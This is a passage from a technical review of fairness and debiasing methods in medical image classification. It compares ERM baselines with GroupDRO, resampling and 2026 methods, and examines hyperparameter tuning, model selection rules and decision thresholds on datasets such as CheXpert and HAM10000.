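The cause of a gap is rarely clear from a real dataset, so Jones and colleagues added a known bias to one group in each of the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute on which they had tested their theory. Over 660 training runs, they compared ERM with methods that remove group information, testing on the unaltered version of each dataset.

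They injected three kinds of bias, each of which makes one probability differ between groups. Here $Z$ is the patient's true condition, $X_Z$ its visible signs, $Y$ the recorded label and $A$ the group.

| Bias | What differs between groups | How they created it |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | $P(X_Z\mid Z,A)$: how the condition looks | Altered the images of one group |
| Prevalence | $P(Z\mid A)$: how common the condition is | Removed examples from one group |
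| Annotation | $P(Y\mid Z,A)$: how annotators label the condition | Changed labels in one group |

Compared with ERM, removing group information helped most when the groups differed in presentation. In that case, it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group, but only where subgroup separability was high, as it is in chest X-rays. It helped little when the groups differed in prevalence or annotation. Across all three biases, its advantage over ERM rose with separability, and the association was statistically significant. When separability was low, it substantially reduced accuracy in both groups.

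When separability is high, meaning the group is easy to recognise, ERM is more likely to use a biased shortcut, so removing the shortcut can help more. The adversary also does less damage to the signs of disease when separability is high, as in the same-distribution tests.

The weak results for prevalence plausibly arise because a method that forces features to be unrelated to the group must distort the signs of disease when prevalence differs between groups in the training data, and this distortion remains when prevalence is equal in the test data.

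A debiasing method that removes group information can spread annotation bias across groups without correcting it. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same disease, and annotators record every case in group A but only 60% of cases in group B. For an obvious case, a model that uses group information learns a score of 1.0 in A and 0.6 in B, while a model without it learns 0.8 for both. The score for B improves, but at a threshold of 0.5 both models make the same decisions.

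For segmentation, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* proposes using group information to correct such errors. The network learns each group's annotation style during training but ignores the borders of outlines in the group with suspect labels. It then draws every new outline in the style of a reference group with more reliable labels. The method depends on identifying that reference group correctly. An automatic version chooses the group with the lower average loss during the first few passes through the data, but a low loss may only mean that the group's lesions are easier to outline.

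Jones and colleagues knew which bias they had added and had data without it for testing, so their experiments make removal look more practical than it usually is. They point out that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead. They also treated the original datasets as unbiased, although clinical data contain differences of their own. The results are therefore better evidence of which kinds of bias a method can handle than of how much it would help in a hospital.

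### Choosing the groups

A method can also fail because it balances the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) opens with the real case of a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Researchers tried to close the gap by balancing the data by sex and by altering the regions of the X-rays that differ between men and women, but neither worked. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well in both sexes.

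Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem in CheXpert, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the diagnosis and a pacemaker as the misleading cue. They selected training images so that having a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. ERM's accuracy fell from 90% on validation data with the same bias to 66% on test data in which pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis.

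Suppose there are 1,000 such training images, 500 for each sex. The pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 475 images of one sex and 400 of the other, and contradicts it in 25 and 100. Balancing by sex changes nothing because the sexes are already balanced, and the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in 87.5% of the images. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis instead reduces that share to half, which makes the pacemaker useless as a cue. A smaller imbalance remains, since only a fifth of the contradictory images come from the first sex. Balancing all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis removes that imbalance too.

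The team built the same structure into three other datasets (handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments) and trained 306 models. They tested GroupDRO, resampling, separate final classifiers for each group, and a method that aligns the groups' features within each diagnosis. The next table averages the results for GroupDRO and resampling over all four datasets. For the attribute that stands in for sex, it shows the lower of the two groups' accuracies and the gap between them.

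| Groups used for balancing | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Sex or its equivalent | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Misleading cue and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Misleading cue, label and sex or its equivalent | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Balancing by the attribute that showed the gap was no better than using random groups, and slightly worse than ERM. Grouping by that attribute also reduced overall performance on the unbiased test in 10 of the 16 dataset-method combinations. Grouping by the cause of the gap raised worst-group accuracy by seven to nine points, though the evaluation still compared the sexes or their equivalents.

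Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by calculating how close each grouping can bring the weighted training data to the test data. The divergence between the two is 0.527 both without balancing and with balancing by sex. It falls to 0.113 with balancing by the cue and label, and to zero with balancing by all three variables. Groupings with a smaller divergence tended to perform better on the unbiased test, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

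The labels for the cue do not have to be perfect. GroupDRO and resampling began to lose performance when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they still beat ERM. Splitting the correct groups more finely made no significant difference, so distinguishing several kinds of pacemaker carries little risk.

The large gains come from an extreme correlation. All models used the same training settings, so ERM was not tuned separately. On the handwritten digits, the team repeated the experiment with a cue that indicated the correct label in 77.5% of images and found the same pattern. They did not study differences in presentation, annotation or group size.

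The paper suggests that unsuitable groups may partly explain why debiasing methods have failed in earlier benchmarks. That is plausible when the test data differ in distribution from the training data, but not when the distributions match, because the pacemaker would still predict the diagnosis. Few datasets record pacemakers or drains. Looking for such a cue among a model's errors may take more work than running another debiasing method, but the experimenter cannot choose the groups reliably without knowing the cause.

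### Moving to another hospital

A new hospital can differ in equipment, patients and labelling practices all at once. A debiasing method helps a model moved there only if it corrects a bias that the new hospital lacks. In *MEDFAIR*, no method significantly beat ERM when a model moved between hospitals or scanners.

Yang, Zhang, Gichoya and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, found that disease classifiers in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology use demographic information as a shortcut. Correcting the shortcuts could reduce the gaps between groups on data from the original source while keeping performance high. However, the models that best balanced fairness and performance on that data were often not the best on data from other sources. Models whose features contained less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings.

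This result is compatible with the lack of a winner in *MEDFAIR*. The 2024 study identifies a property of individual models that correlates with smaller gaps in new places, whereas *MEDFAIR* tests whether a whole method ranks above ERM. An adversarial method may produce some models that transfer well and others that perform poorly. A developer who has no data from the new hospital could measure how well a simple classifier predicts age, sex or race from each model's features. Among models that diagnose equally well, the developer could then choose one whose features contain little of this information. Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital is less reliable.

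*From Detection to Mitigation* reports a more favourable result for a debiasing method that keeps a chest X-ray network's features and replaces the last layer with XGBoost. This classifier builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. Combining XGBoost with active learning, which adds uncertain or under-represented examples to the training data, gave the largest reduction in gaps on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, including in tests on data from the other hospital. The approach fits the finding by Yang and colleagues (2023) that retraining the last layer can be enough, although that finding was for spurious correlation and class imbalance.

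The method's smaller gaps are less surprising given how the researchers tuned it. They scored each hyperparameter setting by its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) minus the gaps in AUPRC by sex, age and race. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged patients who are truly ill at different levels of sensitivity. The original network had gaps of 1.6, 4.1 and 8.7 points, a total of 14.4, so a setting that eliminated all three could lose 14.4 points of overall AUPRC and still receive the same tuning score as the original network.

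In the CheXpert tests, the method raised overall AUPRC while narrowing the gaps between groups. But AUPRC tends to be higher when a disease is more common, even if the model ranks patients equally well. In these data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had an enlarged heart, so part of the difference between groups may reflect prevalence rather than model quality.

### Recent claims to have beaten ERM

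Three papers from 2026 report clearer improvements than the large benchmarks found. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* adds a penalty on differences in error rates. *DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues) sends images from different groups through different combinations of specialised subnetworks. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell) combines many classifiers after adjusting each one for fairness.

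| Method | Main results, ERM → new method | How ERM was tuned | Datasets | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds penalty | Disparity 0.354 → 0.226 and 0.254 → 0.127 | Same fixed settings as other methods | 2 | Six seeds and standard errors, no significance test |
| DuetMoE | Dice 0.674 → 0.761, 0.610 → 0.665 and 0.848 → 0.865 | No separate search described | 3 | Bootstrap intervals that ignore training seeds |
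| OxEnsemble | FairAUC 51.3% → 67.7% and 65.7% → 71.1% | No hyperparameter search | 3 | Three splits and bootstrap intervals, no formal test |

#### The equalised odds penalty

In each training batch, this method searches across age, sex and race for the group whose diseased patients have the lowest average score, and for the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It penalises the model when those patients' scores overlap with the scores of patients who have the opposite diagnosis. The two test datasets contain 3,300 retinal maps for detecting glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR.

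The disparity in the table compares the lowest and highest true positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) and false positive rate (FPR) among the groups:

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min \text{TPR}}{\max \text{TPR}}+\frac{\min \text{FPR}}{\max \text{FPR}}\right).$$

If sensitivity is 80% in one group and 90% in another, and the false positive rates are 10% and 25%, the measure is 0.36. It would still be 0.36 if the false positive rates were 1% and 2.5%, although far fewer patients would receive a false alarm. The measure also does not reveal levelling down.

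The improvement is too large to be explained by variation between random seeds. In the glaucoma data, the disparity by age fell from 0.402 to 0.269, with standard errors of about 0.02, and the disparities by race and sex fell by similar amounts. ERM still had the highest AUC on both datasets, by 0.006 and 0.007. The method therefore beats this ERM model on equality of error rates but not on ranking patients.

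The researchers trained all models for 30 epochs with the same learning rate and batch size, and tuned the strength of their own penalty using both fairness and AUC. The comparison also leaves out the simpler alternative of applying a different threshold to ERM scores for each group. Separate thresholds could reduce the same disparity but, unlike the penalty, would require group labels for new patients.

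#### DuetMoE

DuetMoE uses the patient's group to choose which subnetworks process an image. One version also reads clinical records, and another gives more weight during training to the patients in each group with high loss. Tian and colleagues tested the versions on prostate cancer detection, radiotherapy planning and segmentation of the optic cup, part of the optic nerve. The groups are hospitals, tumour stages or races, depending on the dataset.

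The headline figures compare DuetMoE with other specialised methods. In one radiotherapy test, its gap in Dice between hospitals was 0.061, 30.7% smaller than the 0.088 of an earlier expert-based method. Plain segmentation networks are the closest equivalent to ERM. The table gives Dice scores for radiotherapy grouped by hospital, radiotherapy grouped by tumour stage, and the optic cup. The score in the lowest-scoring hospital rose substantially, from 0.593 with the plain network to 0.723 with DuetMoE.

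Several design choices make the cause of that gain uncertain. In the comparison between hospitals, DuetMoE receives clinical records, which can help a network outline a tumour area whether or not the method is fair. The earlier expert-based method also uses records, and its overall Dice of 0.757 nearly matches DuetMoE's 0.761. For the optic cup, the plain network's score comes from earlier published results rather than a new training run.

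The largest improvement within a group is also based on little data. Among patients with the earliest tumour stage, the 25th percentile of Dice was 0.740, up from 0.625 with a related method, but the test set has only 11 such patients, and the percentile depends on about three of them. For prostate cancer detection, the overall score rose from 0.585 with the plain network to 0.623, but the bootstrap intervals for the two models overlap widely. The lowest-scoring hospital gained only 0.012. The bootstrap intervals also come from one trained version of each model, so they leave out variation between training runs.

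#### OxEnsemble

In many medical datasets, some groups have too few diseased patients to both train a model and adjust it for fairness. OxEnsemble addresses this problem by training 21 small classifiers on the same fixed, pre-trained features. Each classifier is trained on a different part of the data and adjusted on another part to meet a fairness target, such as a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group. The final prediction is a majority vote. Across the ensemble, almost all the data outside the test set are used for both training and fairness adjustment.

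Rystrøm and colleagues prove that a majority vote preserves a minimum sensitivity if, among the diseased patients of each group, the classifiers are more often confidently right than confidently wrong. If the classifiers make independent errors, a sensitivity above 50% in each one is enough. Classifiers that share features and much of their training data do not make independent errors, but in the researchers' tests, violations still became rare above 50%.

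They measure success with FairAUC. For each minimum sensitivity between 50% and 100%, they find the highest accuracy a method can achieve while meeting that minimum in every group, and average these accuracies. A method scores higher by protecting the worst-served group, and levelling down alone cannot improve its score. FairAUC also closely matches what OxEnsemble optimises.

Some of OxEnsemble's gain over ERM comes from combining models, and the rest from its fairness step. On HAM10000, combining models accounts for most of the gain, since ERM scored 65.7%, two ordinary ensembles 69.8% and 69.2%, and OxEnsemble 71.1%. The fairness step appears to contribute much more on Fitzpatrick17k, where ERM scored 51.3%, an ordinary ensemble 57.0%, and OxEnsemble 67.7%.

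The Fitzpatrick17k result is also harder to estimate. Rystrøm and colleagues treat the darkest skin type as its own group, which leaves only 60 positive cases in the smallest group. The test set is a quarter of the data, so it contains about 15 of these cases, and each additional missed case lowers the group's sensitivity by almost seven percentage points.

The experiments fixed the learning rate and ran no hyperparameter search for ERM. They also kept the pre-trained features frozen for every method, which limits overfitting on small datasets but may make ERM perform worse than it could with full training. A stronger test would compare OxEnsemble with a tuned ERM ensemble of the same size, trained on the same data.

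## Tuning the baseline and selecting the model

None of the three 2026 papers that claim to beat ERM describes a separate hyperparameter search for its ERM model, so a better-tuned baseline might have matched some of their improvements. Testing this possibility takes six steps.

1. Split the images into training, validation and test sets by patient, and keep the same split for every method.
2. Choose one backbone, one set of pretrained weights and one augmentation recipe for all methods.
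3. Give every method the same budget of hyperparameter trials.
4. Spend that budget on ERM and Balanced ERM as fully as on the new method.
5. Pick one model per method from the validation results, with the same model selection rule throughout.
6. Retrain each method at its selected setting with new random seeds, and only then score it on the test set.

### Splits and search budgets

Many patients contribute several images. In the versions that Zong and colleagues used, CheXpert has 222,793 images from 64,428 patients, and the retinal collection PAPILA has images of both eyes from 210 people. If 70% of the PAPILA images were randomly assigned to training, about 70% of the test images would have the same patient's other eye in the training set. A network could then score well by recognising the patient, and the test would overstate its performance on new people. The error would probably be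 largest for groups with many images per patient, which would also distort the gap between groups.

Zong and colleagues kept each patient's images together when splitting both datasets. They don't describe doing this for their larger set of brain scans, which has 550 scans from 417 patients. Tan and colleagues also describe only random splits for their two skin datasets.

Giving every method the same number of trials can favour those with fewer hyperparameters. Zong and colleagues allowed 20 trials for each method on each combination of dataset and attribute. ERM had one hyperparameter, the learning rate, while one of the disentanglement methods had five. Suppose a method works well only if each hyperparameter falls in the best fifth of its range. Twenty random trials would include such a setting 99% of the time with one hyperparameter, 56% of the time with two and less than 1% of the time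 with five. The benchmark used a Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose later trials and should do better than this, but the imbalance still favours ERM. The budget should be large enough for the method with the most hyperparameters.

The range of settings searched for each method also matters. Zong and colleagues found that nearly every method did best with a learning rate of around 0.0001. This was well inside the range they searched for ERM, which ran from 0.00001 to 0.001. For most of the other methods it was the lowest rate they tried, and some of them might have done better with an even lower one. When the best setting lies at the edge of a range, the experimenter should widen the range and search again.

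NH-Fair's search range may have disadvantaged penalty methods. Tan and colleagues drew MCDP's penalty strength uniformly between 0.01 and 5, so only about 2% of draws would be below 0.1. Drawing the logarithm of the strength uniformly over the same range would have put 37% of draws there. The chest X-ray results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that small penalties are the most likely to help. The scarcity of small penalties, along with the exclusion of zero, may partly explain MCDP's poor result on HAM10000.

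### Which training choices matter for ERM

Tan and colleagues varied the training choices for ERM one at a time on their seven datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest mean worst-group AUC (%) for each choice on the two medical datasets.

| Choice | Settings compared | HAM10000 | Fitzpatrick17k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, AdamW, Adagrad | 81.7 to 84.7 | 87.9 to 90.5 |
| Batch size | Six sizes from 32 to 1,024 | 83.3 to 86.1 | 85.5 to 89.5 |
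| Network depth | ResNet with 18, 34, 50 or 101 layers | 83.4 to 85.4 | 88.0 to 88.8 |
| L2 weight decay | Tuned or none | 84.7 to 84.9 | 88.3 to 88.4 |

The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the network's weights. Tan and colleagues compared its influence with that of batch size and depth by calculating how much the mean results varied across the settings of each. Across five measures on seven datasets, the optimiser caused the most variation in 23 of the 35 cases. They recommend spending most of the tuning budget on the optimiser and its learning rate, although this calculation gives no separate figure for the learning rate.

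None of the four optimisers was best on every dataset. On HAM10000, SGD, the simplest of them, gave a higher worst-group AUC than Adam (84.7% versus 81.7%). On UTKFace, which contains face photographs, Adam gave a higher worst-group accuracy than SGD (91.8% versus 90.5%). An experimenter who reuses an optimiser chosen for another dataset can therefore weaken the baseline without noticing.

On HAM10000, this mistake would have reversed the benchmark's conclusion. Three of the 13 alternatives had a higher worst-group AUC than the tuned ERM model, which used SGD. If Tan and colleagues had trained ERM with Adam and tuned the other methods as before, 11 of the 13 would have beaten it, and they could have reported that almost any debiasing method helps.

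Starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs usually raised overall performance, especially on smaller datasets such as Fitzpatrick17k. It also tended to help the disadvantaged group, but it did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. A new method that starts from pretrained weights therefore needs an ERM baseline that starts from the same weights.

Deeper networks did not consistently improve results for the worst-served group. L2 weight decay made almost no difference on the medical datasets, so it needs few tuning trials. An L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, lowered worst-group AUC on Fitzpatrick17k to 79.8%.

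Tan and colleagues also give low priority to batch size, the number of images used for each weight update, but their medical results support this less well. On Fitzpatrick17k, worst-group AUC fell from 89.5% with batches of 32 to 85.5% with batches of 1,024, a larger range than the four optimisers produced. One likely reason is that larger batches mean fewer updates per pass through the data, and this training set has only about 13,000 images.

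The main benchmark fixed the batch size at 256 for every method. On HAM10000, ERM with batches of 64 reached a worst-group AUC of 86.1%, higher than every debiasing method except Bias Mimicking. This shows that even a baseline with 100 to 200 tuning trials may have room to improve. It doesn't show that ERM is better, because its AUC had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across runs and smaller batches might have helped the other methods too. Tan and colleagues argue that there are few common optimisers to try but many possible batch sizes. Trying two or three well-spaced sizes still takes little compute, and researchers should retune the learning rate for each.

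### Three rules for choosing a model

Tuning produces many trained models, and those with similar overall performance can have different performance gaps between groups, so the experimenter needs a rule for choosing among them. When Tan and colleagues grouped people in UTKFace by race and age together, some ERM settings had smaller gaps than others at comparable overall accuracy.

Suppose an ERM search yields four candidates, with the following AUCs on validation data.

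| Candidate | Overall | Group A | Group B | Gap | Distance to (0.92, 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.054 |

Overall selection picks the model with the best score over all patients, which is candidate 1. This is the usual rule in machine learning and needs no group labels, but it tends to favour the larger group, here group A.

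Tan and colleagues pick their reference ERM model by distance-to-optimal (DTO) selection. The best observed scores here are 0.92 for group A and 0.86 for group B. No candidate has both, so the rule selects the one nearest to that pair of scores. This is candidate 2, which falls short by 0.02 in group A and 0.01 in group B, a distance of $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.01^2}\approx 0.022$.

Minimax Pareto selection first discards every dominated candidate, which is one that another candidate matches or beats in every group and beats in at least one. This removes candidate 4, because candidates 2 and 3 are both better for each group. Among the other three, switching candidates improves one group's AUC only by lowering the other's. The rule then selects the one with the highest worst-group AUC, which is candidate 3. The Pareto condition matters only when candidates tie for the highest worst-group AUC, because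 a candidate that holds the highest score alone cannot be dominated.

ERM's worst-group AUC is thus 0.80, 0.85 or 0.86, depending on the selection rule. A debiasing method whose selected model has a worst-group AUC of 0.84 would beat ERM by four points if the experimenter chose the ERM model by overall AUC, but would lose by two if the experimenter used minimax Pareto selection.

One extreme candidate can also distort DTO selection by moving the best observed point. If a fifth model scored 0.70 in group A and 0.95 in group B, that point would become (0.92, 0.95). Candidate 3 would then be closer to it than candidate 2, even though the fifth model would itself be a poor choice. In a very small group, a score like 0.95 can easily occur by chance.

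The selection rule should match the aim of the comparison. Minimax Pareto selection suits max-min fairness, while DTO selection suits a developer who also cares about the better-served group. Selection by overall performance shows what a hospital without group labels might get. Reporting results under two rules takes little extra work, since the same search supplies the candidate models for both.

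Zong and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier methods and benchmarks and found no stated selection rule for five of them. Others used validation loss, overall AUC or the worst group's score. A 2021 benchmark by Reddy and colleagues reported the best test result for each measure. This practice selects on the test data and can combine one model's accuracy with another's fairness.

### What changing the rule did to ERM

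Zong and colleagues applied all three selection rules to the same ERM searches on 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, and ranked the rules on each combination, with 1 as the best. For worst-group AUC, the average rank was 1.49 for minimax Pareto selection, 1.93 for DTO selection and 2.53 for overall selection. The difference between minimax Pareto and overall selection was statistically significant. For overall AUC, minimax Pareto selection had a worse average rank than overall selection (2.29 against 1.56), but that difference was not significant.

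In the same benchmark, no debiasing method significantly improved on ERM's worst-group AUC. Zong and colleagues conclude that a developer can improve max-min fairness without debiasing by changing how the model is selected. The contrast between selection rules and debiasing methods is less sharp than it sounds, partly because a rank test can separate three rules more easily than eleven methods.

Ranks also don't show the size of the improvement. Minimax Pareto selection gave a higher worst-group AUC than overall selection in 14 of the 18 combinations, but the median change was about half a point. On the six chest X-ray combinations, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 points. The larger changes came from small datasets and went in both directions. When groups were defined by age, worst-group AUC rose from 57.0% to 65.0% on a dataset of 305 lung CT scans and fell from 98.3% to 91.4% on one of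 384 retinal scans.

Minimax Pareto selection can never give a lower worst-group AUC on validation data than overall selection from the same candidates. The four losses must therefore come from differences between the validation and test patients. A developer with a large dataset should expect a small, fairly dependable benefit from the rule, but one with a few hundred scans cannot be sure of any benefit.

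### Selecting without group labels

All the rules that protect the worst-served group need group labels in the validation data. In their 2023 benchmark, Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute that doesn't need them. They used several criteria to select checkpoints from models trained with many methods. They then compared each selected checkpoint's worst-group accuracy on the test set with that of an oracle, which picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points four of the criteria lost relative to the oracle.

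| Criterion on validation data | Average over six datasets | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Overall AUC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lower of a model's accuracy on diseased patients and its accuracy on healthy ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Neither requires data on patients' age, sex or race.

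CheXpert shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide for selecting a model. About 90% of its images are labelled with some abnormality, so a model that predicts an abnormality in every image is about 90% accurate but misclassifies every normal one. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would rule this model out, because its accuracy on normal images is zero.

Worst-class accuracy looks better as a selection criterion in this benchmark than it might elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the benchmark's groups combine diagnosis and attribute, so a model that fails on healthy patients automatically has a low worst-group score. If the groups were age bands alone, a model could be equally accurate on ill and healthy patients and still perform badly for the oldest. Second, some of the loss from selecting by overall AUC may come from a badly placed decision threshold, and moving the threshold could recover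 it.

Developers who have group labels should use them to select the model, particularly when the groups don't depend on the diagnosis. Worst-class accuracy is a sensible choice when no group labels are available.

### Different rules for the baseline and the challenger

NH-Fair uses DTO to select the ERM model and its own four-zone rule to select models for the methods compared with ERM. If any of a method's models help both groups, the four-zone rule selects whichever of those models has the smallest gap.

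This rule can reject a better model. Suppose the selected ERM model has AUCs of 0.90 in group A and 0.85 in group B. A debiasing method produces two models that improve on ERM in both groups, one with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.88 and another with 0.905 and 0.860. The rule selects the second because its gap is 0.045 instead of 0.050, whereas DTO selection would choose the first, whose AUC is at least 0.02 higher in both groups.

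Tan and colleagues also report what happens when ERM, GroupDRO and RandAugment all use overall selection. These are the worst-group AUCs (%) on HAM10000.

| Selection | ERM | GroupDRO | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC for all three | 83.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| DTO for ERM, the zone rule for the others | 84.7 | 84.0 | 84.7 |

On HAM10000, GroupDRO is 1.6 points ahead of ERM with one shared selection rule but 0.7 points behind with the main benchmark's separate rules, while RandAugment goes from a 1.7-point lead to a tie. Results on this dataset vary by two to three points between runs, so neither ordering is secure. The main results alone would suggest that GroupDRO hurts the worst-served group on HAM10000, but that conclusion depends on the selection rules. On Fitzpatrick17k, GroupDRO was ahead of ERM under both arrangements.

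The two-stage procedure is useful because fairness without harm needs a fixed reference model, such as an ERM model that a hospital already uses. But a single rule is fairer for ranking methods against each other.

The two-stage procedure also needs a control for chance, which a second ERM search with new seeds and the same budget could provide. If a model from this second search also appears to improve on the selected ERM model in both groups, chance may explain a similar result from a debiasing method. The original search cannot serve as the control because any candidate that improved on the selected model in both groups would be closer to the best observed point, so DTO selection would already have chosen it.

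### Gains that disappear on test data

Even a fair selection rule relies on noisy validation scores. NH-Fair ran 12 methods on all seven datasets, giving 84 selections. Only 46 of the selected models helped or harmed the same groups relative to ERM on the test data as on the validation data. Eleven helped the advantaged group and harmed the disadvantaged one on the test data, an outcome the rule never accepts on validation data.

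Part of the explanation is that a search over many settings tends to select ones that scored well by chance. Suppose 100 settings all have a true worst-group AUC of 0.85, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 100 would score about 0.90 on average in validation, but only about 0.85 on a new test set. With 20 settings, the best would score about 0.89 in validation. A method with 100 trials would therefore appear about one point better on validation scores than an equally good baseline with 20. In practice, the errors are correlated because every model is evaluated on the same validation patients, so the inflation is usually smaller.

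The effect is strongest for rules based only on the worst-served group or the gap, because these depend on the group with the fewest diseased patients. The validation set for HAM10000 is as small as its test set, so the model with the smallest gap among 100 or more may be one whose errors happened to cancel out in those images.

Retraining the selected setting with new seeds removes the effect of a lucky training run, but the setting may still have been selected because it happened to suit the validation patients. Averaging over several validation sets, as Zhang and colleagues did with five, reduces this risk. Using five sets makes the search take five times as much compute, which is easiest to manage on the small datasets where averaging helps most.

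## Choosing measures, thresholds and labels

Even with a fair search and a shared selection rule, the result of a comparison can depend on the score used. In the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, ERM was level with the best method on one collection of chest X-rays and more than 30 points behind on another. The task in both was to recognise X-rays labelled "No Finding", meaning free of any abnormality. Groups were defined by combinations of this label, sex and race, and no method could use patients' sex or race in training or model selection. Figures in the table are percentages, and precision is the share of X-rays the model called normal that carry the "No Finding" label.

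| Dataset | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | AUC | Precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | ERM | 78.3 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 71.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Resampling | 78.4 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 5.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | DFR | 78.3 | 67.1 | 85.1 | 72.1 | 20.0 |
| CheXpert | ERM | 88.6 | 41.7 | 85.4 | 42.3 | 5.0 |
| CheXpert | Resampling | 79.6 | 74.3 | 86.3 | 29.0 | 20.1 |
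| CheXpert | DFR | 79.1 | 75.8 | 86.0 | 28.6 | 25.6 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the best method's worst-group accuracy was only 0.1 points above ERM's. On CheXpert, eight methods that compensate for a rare diagnosis scored between 73.7% and 75.8%, against 41.7% for ERM. Their AUCs were only 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than ERM's, so they ranked patients slightly better. An important difference between the datasets is that the label, "No Finding", is less common in CheXpert. Zhang and colleagues count it in 10.02% of CheXpert images and 39.73% of MIMIC-CXR images.

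### How balancing the diagnoses moves the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an X-ray is normal, given everything the image shows. If training gives normal X-rays a weight $w$, the expected cross-entropy loss at score $s$ is

$$-w\,p\ln s-(1-p)\ln(1-s),$$

and the score that minimises it satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight therefore multiplies the predicted odds. When 10% of X-rays are normal, balancing the diagnoses requires a weight of 9. An X-ray with a 10% probability of being normal has odds of 1 to 9, which the weight raises to 1 to 1, or a score of 50%. The table shows the ideal scores under ERM, under full balancing and under a milder scheme that uses the square root of the weight.

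| True probability of being normal | ERM | Square-root weight (3) | Full weight (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

All three columns rank the X-rays in the same order, so the AUC is the same. But if every model labels an X-ray normal when its score reaches 0.5, the true probability that it is normal must be at least 50% under ERM and only 10% under the fully balanced model. The balanced model therefore has a much higher sensitivity to normal X-rays, although it has learned nothing new about the images.

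The CheXpert results follow this pattern. Worst-group accuracy was 41.7% with ERM, 68.5% with square-root weights and 73.7% with full weights. Balancing made little difference on MIMIC-CXR, where it multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, equivalent to lowering the cut-off from 50% to 40%.

In another comparison on CheXpert, two methods ranked patients about equally well overall but differed widely in worst-group accuracy, which depends on the decision threshold. LDAM, which requires a wider margin for rarer labels, had an AUC of 86.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%. DFR had an AUC of 86.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 75.8%. A reader who saw only worst-group accuracy would conclude that DFR was a far better model.

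### How much of the CheXpert gain this explains

On CheXpert, ERM had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, which implies that it recognised roughly 47% of normal X-rays and 93% of abnormal ones. Resampling had a balanced accuracy of 79.0% and recognised an estimated 78% of normal X-rays and 80% of abnormal ones.

If the scores for normal and abnormal X-rays follow bell curves of equal width, changing the threshold of a model with ERM's AUC could bring its accuracy to about 77% on both kinds. That change alone would account for about seven of the nine points that resampling gained in balanced accuracy. The other two would have to come from better ranking or from scores that do not fit the bell-curve assumption.

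This estimate concerns all patients together, and a method could still have improved the ranking within the worst-served group. None of the 20 algorithms in the benchmark is ERM with a tuned threshold, so the published results can't settle the question. The missing test requires no new training if the models are available:

1. Take the selected ERM models and find the cut-off with the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation data.
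2. Do the same for every other method.
3. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test data at those cut-offs.

If ERM with a tuned threshold came within a point or two of the other methods, the threshold would explain nearly all of the CheXpert result. If it stayed well below 70%, balancing must also have helped the worst-served group in some other way. Until someone runs this test, the result is weak evidence that debiasing beats ERM on CheXpert. Any comparison that scores decisions at a fixed threshold should include ERM with a tuned threshold as a baseline.

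ERM's score on CheXpert was also unstable. In a separate comparison of network types, Yang and colleagues report 59.2% worst-group accuracy for ERM with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on everyday photographs, apparently the same design as in their main results. DFR scored about 75% in both the main results and this comparison.

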